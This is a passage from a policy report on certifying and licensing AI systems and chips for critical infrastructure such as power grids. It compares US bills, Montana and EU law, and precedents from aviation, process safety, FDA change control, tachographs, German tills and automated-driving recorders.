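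Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Both positions could be true, because Nvidia may be able to meet a requirement that smaller chipmakers would find difficult. But the company's recent conduct supports Foster on the basic point. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's Fleet Intelligence tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Even if most of these are recent models, they provide only around 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, based on Epoch AI's total. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in its audits. Nvidia's requirement that foreign cloud companies use the tool is a business term, not a law.

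Some companies want the legal requirement. Six of them told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. CNAS proposed a similar bargain in 2024, but the Act only calls for the department to recommend where export controls could be more flexible for chips with security mechanisms, and doesn't oblige it to relax any.

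Foster's next bill would go much further. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce legislation in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced graphics processors, which would be verified before a chip could connect. This appears to be the closest thing to a chip licence that any member of Congress has announced. If "connect" means joining a network, an unlicensed chip could still run on its own, which a check at startup would prevent. The short description also doesn't mention the model on the chip, so an untested balancing system could presumably run on a licensed processor.

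### Permission to buy and permission to rent

American law already requires licences to export some AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new Commerce Department rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. A data centre that broke the conditions after delivery would face penalties, but its chips would keep working.

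The defence bill also extends licensing from buying chips to using them. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that it would make the department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld report. Without such a rule, a foreign company can avoid an export control by renting chips in somebody else's data centre. Cloud providers could enforce the rule by cutting off customers who lacked permission. But it is a national security rule about who may rent a chip, so a permitted customer could use the chip to run a power grid without showing that the AI was safe.

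### Bills that license the model

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 deal with the most capable AI models. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described the proposals that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but its regulator could block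 a model.

These legal rules apply to developers, and their evaluations could serve as something like a certificate. Little in them applies to a utility that adapts an approved model for a new job. Suppose a model passed every test for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the utility then connected it to its batteries. The approval would cover the model's release but wouldn't show that the model could keep the grid's frequency steady.

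Enforcement after release would also be difficult. If the regulator approved a model and later found a serious flaw, it could order the developer to withdraw it, but copies on customers' own machines would keep running until the customers switched them off. A chip licence that named the model could stop those copies when the licence expired, though an automatic stop would carry risks if the model was helping to run a power grid.

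### Montana protects the right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 covers the situation in this example, where an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company that deploys the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. If the company has already prepared a plan under federal requirements, it can use that instead.

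The duty is light. The company writes the policy after deploying the system, so it can deploy without permission, and no outside body has to certify the system or its chips.

The rest of the Act would make hardware licensing harder to impose. Any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana agency that wanted to put expiring licences on a utility's chips would have to meet that test. Preventing blackouts is surely a compelling interest, but the utility could argue that inspections and a manual override would serve it with less interference. A federal licensing law would not have to meet this test, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

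### Europe checks the AI and the hardware separately

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the American measures in regulating particular uses. From 2 December 2027, the supplier of a high-risk AI system for electricity supply must put it through a conformity assessment, a check it must pass before anyone sells or uses it. The supplier must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

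For critical infrastructure, the supplier carries out the AI Act's assessment itself. It compares its quality procedures, technical documents and design with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Authorities can ask for the evidence and order a non-compliant system off the market. In this report's terms, the Act has a strong legal rule but a weak certificate, because the supplier that signs the certificate also wants to sell the system. Medical device law often requires an independent body's approval as well.

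The Act doesn't require a special chip. The supplier does have to describe in its technical documents the hardware the system is meant to run on, and state in its instructions the hardware resources the system needs. The company that uses the system has to follow those instructions. A cautious supplier could therefore write that its balancing system must run only on a particular certified chip, and a grid company that ran it on another machine would be breaking the law. Suppliers don't have to write this, and those that want more customers have a reason not to.

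Two other provisions resemble parts of the hardware proposals. The first requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to the system, unless the supplier planned and documented the change at the outset. That exception is one way to handle weekly updates. The second requires that the people overseeing the system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. This control is for the operator, and it doesn't let a regulator stop the system remotely or shut the system down automatically on a set date.

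Hardware security falls mainly under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after those for high-risk AI. Makers will have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities, but they can check their own compliance for most products.

The rules are tighter for products on two lists. "Important" products include tamper-resistant microprocessors, which need an outside assessment. "Critical" products include smartcards, smart meter gateways and some other security hardware. The European Commission can require critical products to have a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, with an assurance level of at least "substantial". The critical list does not name AI chips, but the Commission can add categories, for example when essential services such as electricity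 depend critically on them.

If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This spares the supplier a duplicate check, but doesn't require the system to run on a certified chip.

The table sorts the American and European measures by the parts they contain.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legal rule | Certificate | Technical lock |
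|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the negotiated defence bill | Exporters must be able to account for data-centre AI chips abroad | None for the chip; a company may vouch for its location | None required |
| Foster's planned bill | Announced for 2027 | A licence to operate an advanced graphics processor | None described | A check before the chip connects |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Before Congress | The government could block dangerous models | Evaluations of models | None among the main provisions |
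| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | A risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | None | None |
| EU AI Act, for electricity supply | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | The system must meet safety requirements before use | The supplier's own declaration | None, though the operator must be able to stop the system |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties start on 11 December 2027 | Products must be secure and makers must fix flaws | The Commission can require one for critical products | None |

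### What it would take to join the European laws

If the EU wanted the grid company's balancing system to run only on certified chips, the Commission could begin by adding AI chips to the list of critical products. It would have to show that electricity companies or other essential services depended on them, which would be hard while most utilities use AI only to advise their staff.

It would then need a certification scheme with security claims suited to AI chips. The EU already has a scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international method in which a laboratory tests a product against a written set of security claims. Somebody would still have to write the claims for an AI chip. They could cover the chip's root of trust, its signed statements about its software, and its resistance to tampering by its owner.

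A certificate under the Cyber Resilience Act would only be a condition for selling the chip. To make it a condition for running the AI, the EU would also have to change the rules under the AI Act. A technical standard could recommend certified chips, and following it would make it easier for suppliers to show that they comply with the Act, but they could choose to show this another way. To make certified chips mandatory, the EU would probably have to amend the Act to name the uses covered, such as electricity supply, and the level of certificate each one needs.

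An expiring chip licence would need further legislation, because neither law creates an authority to issue licences or lets a regulator make a chip stop working. Lawmakers would have to decide who signs the licences, how long they last, and what a power company could do if a renewal did not arrive.

Joining the laws in this way would also mean that an independent laboratory examined the chip, while only the supplier vouched for the AI system controlling the batteries. If the aim is to prevent blackouts, requiring an outside assessment of the balancing system would be a more useful first amendment than requiring a certificate for the chip.

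## How do aviation, process plants and medicine certify safety equipment before use?

Aviation regulators check both the electronics in an aircraft and what the whole aircraft does, combining two kinds of approval that European law keeps apart for AI. Chemical plants rely on a separate device that can shut the process down. Medical regulators have had to work out how to approve AI that keeps changing. None of these industries enforces its rules with chip licences that expire.

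### An aircraft and the parts inside it

Before airlines can fly a new American aircraft model, its maker needs a type certificate, which is a finding by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the agency's safety standards. Sovero (2026) explains in *Aircraft Certification* that Part 21 of the federal aviation rules governs the process, which has up to eight phases, and that Part 25 contains the standards for airliners.

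The approved design specifies the electronic parts and the software version, so the maker needs approval to change either. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs permission to carry passengers. Installing an unapproved flight computer would make the aircraft illegal to fly, but the engines would still start, so aviation has a legal rule and a certificate but no lock. It can rely on signed maintenance records, inspections and the threat of losing a licence because airlines and mechanics are easy to find and, like the grid company, have a lot to lose.

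The central safety rule concerns catastrophic failures, which are roughly those that would destroy the aircraft or kill most people on board. Each one "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure", in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces. FAA guidance puts the limit for "extremely improbable" at one in a billion per flight hour, according to *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article about it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The goal is less than one accident from system failures in ten million hours, and a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one:

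10<sup>-7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for each.

FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines the limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, as an average over the working life of every aircraft of the type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure right at the limit would happen 0.06 times on average, so it would probably never happen. If the type had 100 possible catastrophic failures, all at the limit, the fleet would have about six accidents.

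Engineers cannot confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by flying, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without the failure, or around 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. They instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10<sup>-5</sup> × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 10<sup>-10</sup>.

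Adding a second computer that runs the same program doesn't protect against software errors, because both computers will have the same ones. Aviation instead requires what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. So even aviation, which is known for its failure-rate target, has no measured failure rate for its software.

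The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E. At level A, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the developer has to trace every system requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way of complying, but a company that chooses this way has to follow it in every applicable respect.

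DO-254 does a similar job for airborne electronic hardware. It suits chips that an aviation company designs itself, because the company has all the design records. A company that buys a commercial processor doesn't have those records, so it has to study the chip's known faults, stay within the chipmaker's limits, and work out what happens to the aircraft if the chip fails. A grid regulator that wanted to certify an Nvidia processor could ask a utility for much the same evidence.

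### What Boeing checked for itself

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In each crash, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

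A catastrophic failure must not result from a single fault, so this design should not have passed. It passed because Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, and key FAA staff didn't know.

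Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises some manufacturers to appoint employees who make findings on its behalf. During the MAX programme, it delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing's appointees. They knew the aircraft better than any official could, but their employer was hurrying to compete with Airbus.

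Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical new features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA cites the Act in its guidance on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not do the work alone.

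A hardware lock that checked for approved computers and approved software would have let both MAX flights take off, because the aircraft had both. The mistake was in the safety case. The supplier of a balancing system could make the same mistake by assuming that control-room staff will notice a bad command within four seconds, and then classing bad commands as a minor hazard. Under the EU's AI Act, that supplier would also carry out the assessment.

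### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation's usual software checks don't work well on neural networks. One check measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input exercises every neuron in a neural network to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent. Testers also can't trace an individual weight back to a written requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

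The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules for AI before it approves much of it. It published its first AI proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the public's comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, the two most critical, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It also prohibits systems that learn while in service. Developers have to retrain them on the ground and introduce each new version through a controlled change, EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

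A human supervisor does not remove the need for this evidence. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asked whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Asking this might have exposed the problem with the four-second assumption.

The FAA is starting with individual projects, the best known of which is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a task at level D, where a wrong answer would do little harm and the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, consider this proof that existing processes can certify new algorithms, but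 it is weak evidence for anything more critical than altitude advice.

Both regulators are waiting for a joint industry standard, ED-324. Its drafters had planned to publish it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs.

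EASA's approach requires an AI system to run on hardware and software consistent with the platform the developer validated. If the platform changes, the old certificate does not carry over automatically, and the developer must work out which parts of the approval still hold. This ties the system's approval to its chips through paperwork alone. In its 2024 roadmap, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA suggests that AI which keeps learning may need "recurrent certification". That would resemble a renewable licence, except that renewal would depend on new evidence about how the AI performs.

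In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center show how a neural network might meet a much stricter test. Collision-avoidance systems can use a table that lists the right manoeuvre for each combination of positions and movements. Even a heavily reduced version of one table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but recent flight computers have about half a gigabyte. The researchers trained small networks to imitate simplified tables, then checked the networks' answers against every entry. The networks got at least 97 per cent right. The researchers stored the entries the networks got wrong in a small correction table, which the computer consults before it uses the network.

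The combination gives the right answer for every entry in the table, and for horizontal manoeuvres it takes up almost a thousand times less space. The guarantee covers only the listed situations, and real aircraft also encounter situations that fall between them. The full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than these demonstrations. Still, a regulator would want this kind of proof, which was possible because a table of right answers already existed. No such table exists for controlling a power grid or for chatbots.

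### A second controller with one job

Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs at 12 bar and could burst at 30. A main controller adjusts the flow of ingredients to keep the pressure steady. A separate safety instrumented system has its own pressure sensor, small computer and valve. If the pressure reaches 20 bar, the computer closes the valve and the reaction dies down. The main controller can't overrule it. An engineer could replace the main controller with an AI system without changing the safety system's function, although the safety system might have to act more often.

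The process industry grades these systems by safety integrity level, using the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. For a system that is needed no more than once a year, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. The last column assumes exactly one dangerous rise in pressure each year.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Average time between failures to protect |
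|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

At level 3, safety equipment that faces one demand a year fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. If a badly tuned AI controller caused ten dangerous rises a year, the same equipment would fail to protect the reactor once in 100 to 1,000 years. The standards switch to a limit on failures per hour when demands are that frequent. The quality of the main controller therefore still matters, even with a good safety system.

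The failure rates come from ordinary measurements. Suppose a valve of this type jams once in 100 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. If staff test it once a year, a jammed valve goes unnoticed for six months on average. The chance that it is jammed at any given moment is therefore

1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 200,

which is within level 2. Monthly tests reduce the chance to 1 in 2,400, within level 3. The sensor and the computer can fail too, and their chances of failure add to the valve's. A plant can buy a computer certified for level 3, connect it to a valve that nobody tests, and end up with a level 1 system. A certified AI chip could give the same false comfort.

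The link between equipment certification and permission to operate varies by jurisdiction. Under European law, sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must submit a safety report before they start, and the authorities must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient. American workplace rules generally don't require advance permission, but owners must follow recognised engineering practice. In both places, plants often buy independently certified equipment because this makes it easier to show that the whole system meets its required safety level.

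Integrity levels are based on parts that fail by accident, and failures caused by an attacker don't occur at a steady rate. In 2017, hackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to reprogram its Triconex safety controllers. They appear to have made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down. The owner could not have used a level 3 rating to judge how likely such an attack was to succeed.

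### Approving next year's changes today

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including some software, for a stated use. For many devices, the maker only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a much weaker test than aviation's. The maker's documents list compatible scanners or computers, but no chip checks that a hospital uses them.

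AI is hard to fit into this arrangement because its makers want to keep retraining it. If every significant change needed a new application, they would either overwhelm the FDA with applications or leave known errors uncorrected. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers can avoid this by submitting a plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the first version of this guidance to December 2024 and the current one to August 2025.

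A hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it every three months on images from new models of scanner. Under the plan, each version must detect at least 95 per cent of strokes in a set of test scans and raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy patients. A version that meets both limits can go out to hospitals; otherwise, they keep the old one. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to look for tumours as well, because that is a new use.

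The plan has to keep the test reliable as well as set the pass mark. If a maker tries enough versions on the same scans, one will eventually pass by luck, so the FDA would want to know where the test scans come from and how often the maker can reuse them.

This would help the grid company, which could otherwise need 52 approvals a year for its weekly updates. Its regulator could approve one plan for retraining the model on recent demand, with set limits on forecasting error and on how far the grid's frequency may stray in simulated storms. The plan would not cover giving the model control of substations.

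If a chip accepted only approved models, every retrained model would need a new approval, because its fingerprint would change. A testing laboratory could run the agreed tests on each version and add its fingerprint to the approved list if it passed, without waiting for an official. Updates would be quicker if the supplier ran the tests itself, but the regulator would then be trusting the supplier much as the FAA trusted Boeing.

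### What the AI would have to have in common with a valve

These regimes work best for equipment with a known failure rate, a defined task and a fixed design. The table compares different systems.

| System | How often does it fail? | Is the task defined? | Does the design stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure shutdown | Measured for each part | Yes, one action at one threshold | Yes |
| Flight computer | Measured for the hardware; the software relies on development checks | Yes | Yes, between approved changes |
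| AI that flags strokes | Error rates on test scans | Yes | It changes within an approved plan |
| AI that balances a grid | Mostly simulated before use | Largely | The company retrains it often |
| General-purpose AI model | Known only for particular tests | No | The developer replaces it often |

A trial period would give the grid regulator only limited evidence that the balancing system is safe. A system that causes a blackout every four months on average, which would be intolerable, still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. A year without blackouts therefore can't rule out even that failure rate with more than 95 per cent confidence. Frequent updates make this worse, because a version that runs for one week builds up only 168 hours of experience before its successor starts again from zero. The regulator could count earlier versions' experience only if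 it had good reason to think the new one would behave similarly.

The lack of a defined task is a bigger obstacle for general-purpose models. Testers can run a stroke detector on thousands of scans like those it will process in hospitals, but nobody can assemble a similar sample of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. A regulator can avoid this problem by approving the model for one job at a time, as Saparning proposes and as the FDA does with medical devices.

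A separate shutdown device avoids most of these problems, because its designer doesn't have to understand the AI. On a European grid, which runs at 50 hertz, a small certified device could measure the frequency independently. If the frequency left the range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz, the device would disconnect the AI from the batteries and switch them to a simple controller that charges when the frequency is high and discharges when it is low. If the AI made one dangerous error a year, a device certified to safety integrity level 2 would fail to act once every 100 to 1,000 years. The company could retrain the model every night without invalidating the device's certificate.

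The device would need its own sensor, power supply and chip, so that a fault in the AI's machine could not disable it too. Its limits would have to be loose enough that it didn't keep dropping the AI during harmless disturbances, but tight enough that it acted in time. It would not detect an overloaded power line while the frequency was normal, so the company would need other sensors for that. Even so, for a grid regulator with a limited budget, certifying this device looks like a better first step than certifying the AI chip. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed the same arrangement for aviation, called run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the AI in operation and a backup can take over. It still called for new AI standards.

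Shutdown devices need something to measure. Pressure and frequency have safe ranges, but no gauge shows that a general-purpose model is helping someone plan an attack. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches* cites safety instrumented systems as an established form of emergency shutdown. It also lists what someone would need to find out before stopping a dangerous AI system, including where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. Chemical plant engineers settle these questions years in advance, when they decide where to put the shutdown valve.

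## Where does the law already require a certified device inside a machine?

The law requires certified devices in European lorries and German tills, and UN rules require a recorder in cars with automated driving. In 1993 the US government also tried to get its own encryption chip into telephones. Unlike the owner of a chemical plant, who usually wants the shutdown valve to work, a lorry driver who earns more by driving longer may want the device that records driving hours to fail. A restaurant owner who hides cash sales has a similar interest in the till. A chip licence would face the same difficulty, because the lock would be in equipment that belongs to the people it restricts.

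### A recorder in every lorry

Drivers of lorries over 3.5 tonnes in the EU may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) sets out these limits, which protect other road users from tired drivers and protect honest firms from competitors who overwork their staff. The police can't follow every lorry, so the law requires a tachograph, which records when the lorry moves and who is driving.

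Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), a digital tachograph records the driver's hours, speed, distance, repairs, faults and, at certain points in the day, position. A sensor at the gearbox sends a movement signal to a unit in the cab. Both the unit and a personal smart card that the driver inserts store the driver's hours. An approved workshop seals the connections, so interference should leave a visible trace. Workshops check the seals and the device at least every two years.

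A tachograph maker needs type approval from an EU country before selling a new model. The application must include certificates for the device's security, its functions, and its ability to work with other approved units and cards. The maker must also notify the approval authority before changing any software or hardware, and the authority may ask for new certificates. These rules are workable for tachograph makers because the device's job changes little from year to year, whereas the grid company wants to update its balancing model every week.

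The security test is fairly modest. The certification body has to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit the device's known weaknesses. That is a sensible standard against a dishonest haulage firm, but an AI company that wanted to defeat a chip could hire a laboratory to work on it for months.

### Who issues the keys and cards

Officers trust a tachograph's records because of a chain of digital signatures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) describes three levels of keys. At the top, a European authority under the European Commission's responsibility holds a secret key and uses it to certify each country's public key. *Appendix 11* of the technical rules requires a national authority to certify each device's public key. The device signs its own records, and an officer's equipment can check the whole chain, even for a lorry from another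 country.

The European authority needs its secret key only when it certifies a national key, so it can keep that key offline most of the time. An authority that renewed licences for 10,000 chips every thirty days would use its signing key far more often, giving attackers more opportunities to misuse it. That authority could copy the tachograph system and sign the licences with a lesser key. If the lesser key were stolen, the authority could replace it without changing the key built into the chips.

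The cards work more like renewable licences. A driver card lasts at most five years. Workshop staff need their own cards to calibrate tachographs, and these last at most one year. Before renewing a workshop card, the authority has to check that the workshop still meets its standards.

The rules also allow for lost cards. The authority has eight working days from receiving a detailed request to replace one, and the driver can keep driving without it for up to 15 days. The grid company would need a similar allowance for a chip licence that arrived late. The lorry still runs without a valid card, but the tachograph records the offence and the police decide what to do about it.

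### Tampering after twenty years

EU countries must check at least 3 per cent of drivers' working days. They averaged 4.7 per cent in 2021 and 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Officers checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside and found about 1.53 million offences.

Newer tachographs help officers choose which lorries to stop. As a lorry passes, an officer can read a few warning signs by radio, such as the latest attempted security breach or the longest interruption to the power supply. The radio reading can't lead to an automatic fine, so officers have to inspect the lorry first. They must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests tampering or misuse.

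Manipulation and misuse of tachographs made up 6 per cent of roadside offences in 2021 and 2022, up from 4 per cent in the previous two years. Those shares work out to about 92,000 offences, up from 54,000. Fewer vehicles were checked in the later period, so the rate roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 offences per 1,000 vehicles checked.

This could mean that more drivers cheated or that officers got better at finding them, and nobody knows how much tampering officers missed. Detection clearly varies between countries. In the Netherlands, manipulation and misuse accounted for 35 per cent of roadside offences, and it is hard to believe that drivers there behave so differently from those in the rest of Europe.

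Enforcement also depends on training and equipment, and both declined. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of analysis devices fell from about 13,000 to 8,336. The European Commission still concludes in its *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) that overall enforcement and compliance improved. That is hard to verify, because recorded offences of all kinds rose from 2.1 to 2.7 per 100 working days checked.

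Tachograph violations continue. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reported arrests in Spain in November. The same month, Danish police fined a lorry driver 108,000 kroner (about €14,500) for having an illegal tachograph and making sixteen trips without inserting a card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

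Someone can cheat a tachograph without breaking its cryptography by altering the movement signal before it reaches the device, which will then validly sign a false record. Satellite positioning makes this harder, because the tachograph can detect that the lorry is moving while its sensor reports no movement. AI attestation has a similar weakness, because a doctored machine can pass the regulator's request to a genuine chip elsewhere.

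The EU has repeatedly redesigned the tachograph in response to fraud. Digital tachographs arrived in 2006, and *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* mentions an update in 2009 to prevent fraud. New vehicles have needed a smart tachograph with satellite positioning since June 2019 and a second version since August 2023. Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026) says a final version became compulsory in new vehicles on 24 December 2025. This version can authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which makes it harder to give it a false position.

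Old tachographs remain in use long after a redesign. The European Commission lets lorries that stay within one country keep first-generation digital devices until they wear out. Those devices sign data using SHA-1, a hash function that researchers showed how to attack in practice in 2017. AI chips become obsolete sooner than lorries, but a regulator would still have to plan for old chips with weaknesses that nobody can repair.

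The United States has relied more on manufacturers' honesty, letting them certify their own electronic logging devices, the American equivalent of the tachograph. Transport Online's *VS schrappen 133 elektronische tachografen* (2026) reported in November that the government had removed 133 devices from its approved list, the largest removal so far, after finding serious fraud at several suppliers. European-style certification makes it harder for a maker to sell a device designed for fraud, though it doesn't prevent drivers from tampering.

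### A signature for every sale

Some German businesses used till software that deleted cash sales after the customer had left, reducing the tax they owed. A law passed in December 2016 therefore required electronic tills to have a security module certified by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) from 1 January 2020. Businesses with electronic tills must also give every customer a receipt. Breaking the rules on tills can lead to a fine of up to €25,000.

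A sale goes through four steps:

1. The till tells the module that a sale has started. The module assigns the next transaction number and records the time.
2. When the customer pays, the till sends the amounts, tax rates and method of payment.
3. The module adds the finishing time and signs the record with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The till stores the signed record and prints the details needed to check it on the receipt.

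Suppose a café's records skip from transaction 1042 to 1044. The gap shows that someone has removed a sale. If the owner instead changes a €45 sale to €4.50, no transaction number is missing, but the signature no longer matches the record.

An owner who takes cash without using the till leaves no gap in its record. The duty to issue receipts helps with this, and tax inspectors can visit without warning, buy a coffee and then ask to see the record of the sale. A signed log would have the same limit as the till's record. It could show that the grid company had deleted a command to its batteries, but not that it had sent one from another machine.

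Germany allowed three years for this, which wasn't enough. The BSI certified the first modules less than two weeks before the duty began. In November 2019, the finance ministry had already said that tax offices would not object to tills without modules until the end of September 2020. Most German states then gave businesses until the end of March 2021 if they had ordered a module in time or met similar conditions. A chip rule with a fixed starting date could run into the same problem, and a regulator could hardly switch off a working power grid because certification was late.

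A business whose module breaks can keep selling if its receipts show the failure and it gets the module repaired promptly.

Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of how much extra tax the German modules have brought in. A simple comparison of tax receipts before and after 2020 would not isolate their effect, because the pandemic closed restaurants and the government temporarily cut VAT. The OECD's *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) reported that VAT revenue in the affected sectors rose by 15 per cent in Hungary in the first year of its electronic tills. But Hungarian tills send their data to the tax authority online, so some of the increase may have come from the reporting rather than the secure hardware.

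German law also left a large gap by letting businesses use a cash box with no electronics. In their 2025 agreement, the coalition parties promised to make electronic tills compulsory from 2027 for businesses with annual sales above €100,000. A rule requiring certified AI chips would have a similar gap if companies could move the same work to exempt processors.

### No recorder, no automated driving

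An automated lane keeping system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorway-type roads, and the driver takes over when prompted. UN Regulation No 157, which took effect on 22 January 2021, sets the conditions for approving vehicles with such systems. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States and China are not on the list.

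To get type approval, the vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. The recorder must protect its data against manipulation, such as someone erasing an entry after a crash.

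The regulation also makes a working recorder one of the conditions for switching on the automated system. If the recorder fails, the car can't drive itself, though a person can still drive it. This is the closest precedent for letting an automated system run only with specified hardware, and it combines a legal rule, an approval and a technical lock.

The approval still isn't a chip licence. It covers a type of vehicle, it doesn't expire every thirty days, and no regulator holds a key that can stop an individual car. The rule also specifies the recorder, not the processor that runs the driving software.

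The recorder's data doesn't show why a car made a mistake. An entry might show that the system was driving at 14:03 and asked the driver to take over four seconds before a crash, but not why the system failed to recognise a stationary lorry. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN expert group sees the recorder's main purposes as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, with settling liability as a secondary use.

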